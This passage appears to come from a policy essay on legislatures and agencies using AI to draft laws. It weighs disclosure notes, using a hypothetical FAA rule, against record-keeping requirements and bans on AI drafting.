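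Funding staff does the most to preserve expertise, but is also the easiest remedy to cut. Wilson wants $1 million for a six-person office to train members and staff in using AI, or about $167,000 per person. At that rate, the $5.4 million for the Library's platform would pay for about 32 people, compared with the 78 attorneys in the House's drafting office. The Library may still need the platform, but a legislature that compares the costs of software and staff is less likely to treat software as a free replacement for lawyers.

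### What would disclosure reveal about one regulation?

The Transportation Department had reportedly used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule by January 2026, but outsiders still cannot tell which one. Suppose the FAA had to follow Public Citizen's disclosure proposal, and the published rule contained this note:

> The agency used Google Gemini to draft parts of the preamble. Agency staff reviewed all text.

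The note would make clear which rule it was. Pilots and airlines could look up every study in the preamble during the comment period, instead of hoping that a lawyer would later notice an invented one. They would also have a better argument for getting the prompts if they asked for them.

But the note would not show who made the policy. An FAA official might have spent weeks on the rule and used Gemini to tidy the prose, or might have typed a few keywords and accepted the output. The same two sentences would be true in either case. Readers also would not learn which alternatives Gemini had left out, whether it had supplied an estimate without evidence, or whether the review took four days or twenty minutes. If the agency had used another AI tool to decide which rule to change, a note about drafting would not mention it.

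The note would also become less informative as more agencies used AI. If 5 rules in 100 carried it, critics could read those five with special care, but if 95 did, it would barely help them decide which rules to examine. The same would happen if cautious lawyers added the note to every rule in case someone had used a spelling tool with AI in it.

A longer note could fill most of these gaps. It would list what officials had decided before they asked for a draft, which provisions and estimates came from the model, and who adopted each one and why. For the FAA rule, this might take a page. An official could lie in it too, but an auditor could check it against the prompts. Disclosure therefore works much better when the agency must also keep a record.

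Officials also need to be able to admit using AI without being penalized for it. In October 2026, opposition politicians attacked South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, for citing Google's Gemini in support of his position on who may attend cabinet meetings, NPR reports. He would have avoided the criticism if he had used the same answer without naming its source. A disclosure rule that covers everyone reduces this penalty, because an official who admits to using AI no longer stands out.

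### Should legislatures ban AI drafting?

The best argument for a ban is that the milder rules all depend on officials thinking for themselves. Nobody can verify that they do, and they are under constant pressure to stop. A Republican press secretary whose office limits AI complained that other offices had an unfair advantage, and said of her own, "We could churn out so many op-eds". If every office had to write its own text, none would gain an advantage by thinking less. Young staff would learn to draft, and members would have colleagues who could explain the bill. Lawmaking would be slower, but voters may be better served by a legislature that passes fewer laws and understands them.

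The argument fails if people can break the ban unnoticed, and at present they can. AI is built into ordinary office software, and detectors make too many mistakes to justify punishing anyone. Honest staff would stop using AI while others would hide their use, so the legislature would lose the records and open discussion it needs to catch mistakes. Lobbyists could still use AI for the model bills they give legislators, and a ban on members' use would make those bills more attractive. The ban would most hurt legislators without staff, such as South Dakota's part-time members.

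A ban could also remove a useful check on human mistakes. Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar, told NPR that AI might reduce errors and prejudice in lawmaking. Even a ban limited to first drafts would leave it unclear whether a model that suggests a better definition of "customer" is checking the bill or writing it.

The case against a ban is stronger for ordinary drafting, but a narrower ban is much easier to defend where officials would otherwise let an AI's choice stand by doing nothing. A legislature could require a named member to move every amendment, and an agency could require a named official to give reasons for every repeal. Neither rule requires detecting AI, because both would apply to text from a chatbot, a contractor or a lobbyist. Both would slow the work somewhat, and an official could still sign without thinking. But the name and the reasons would be on file, so a tenant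 who lost her boiler inspection would know whom to ask.
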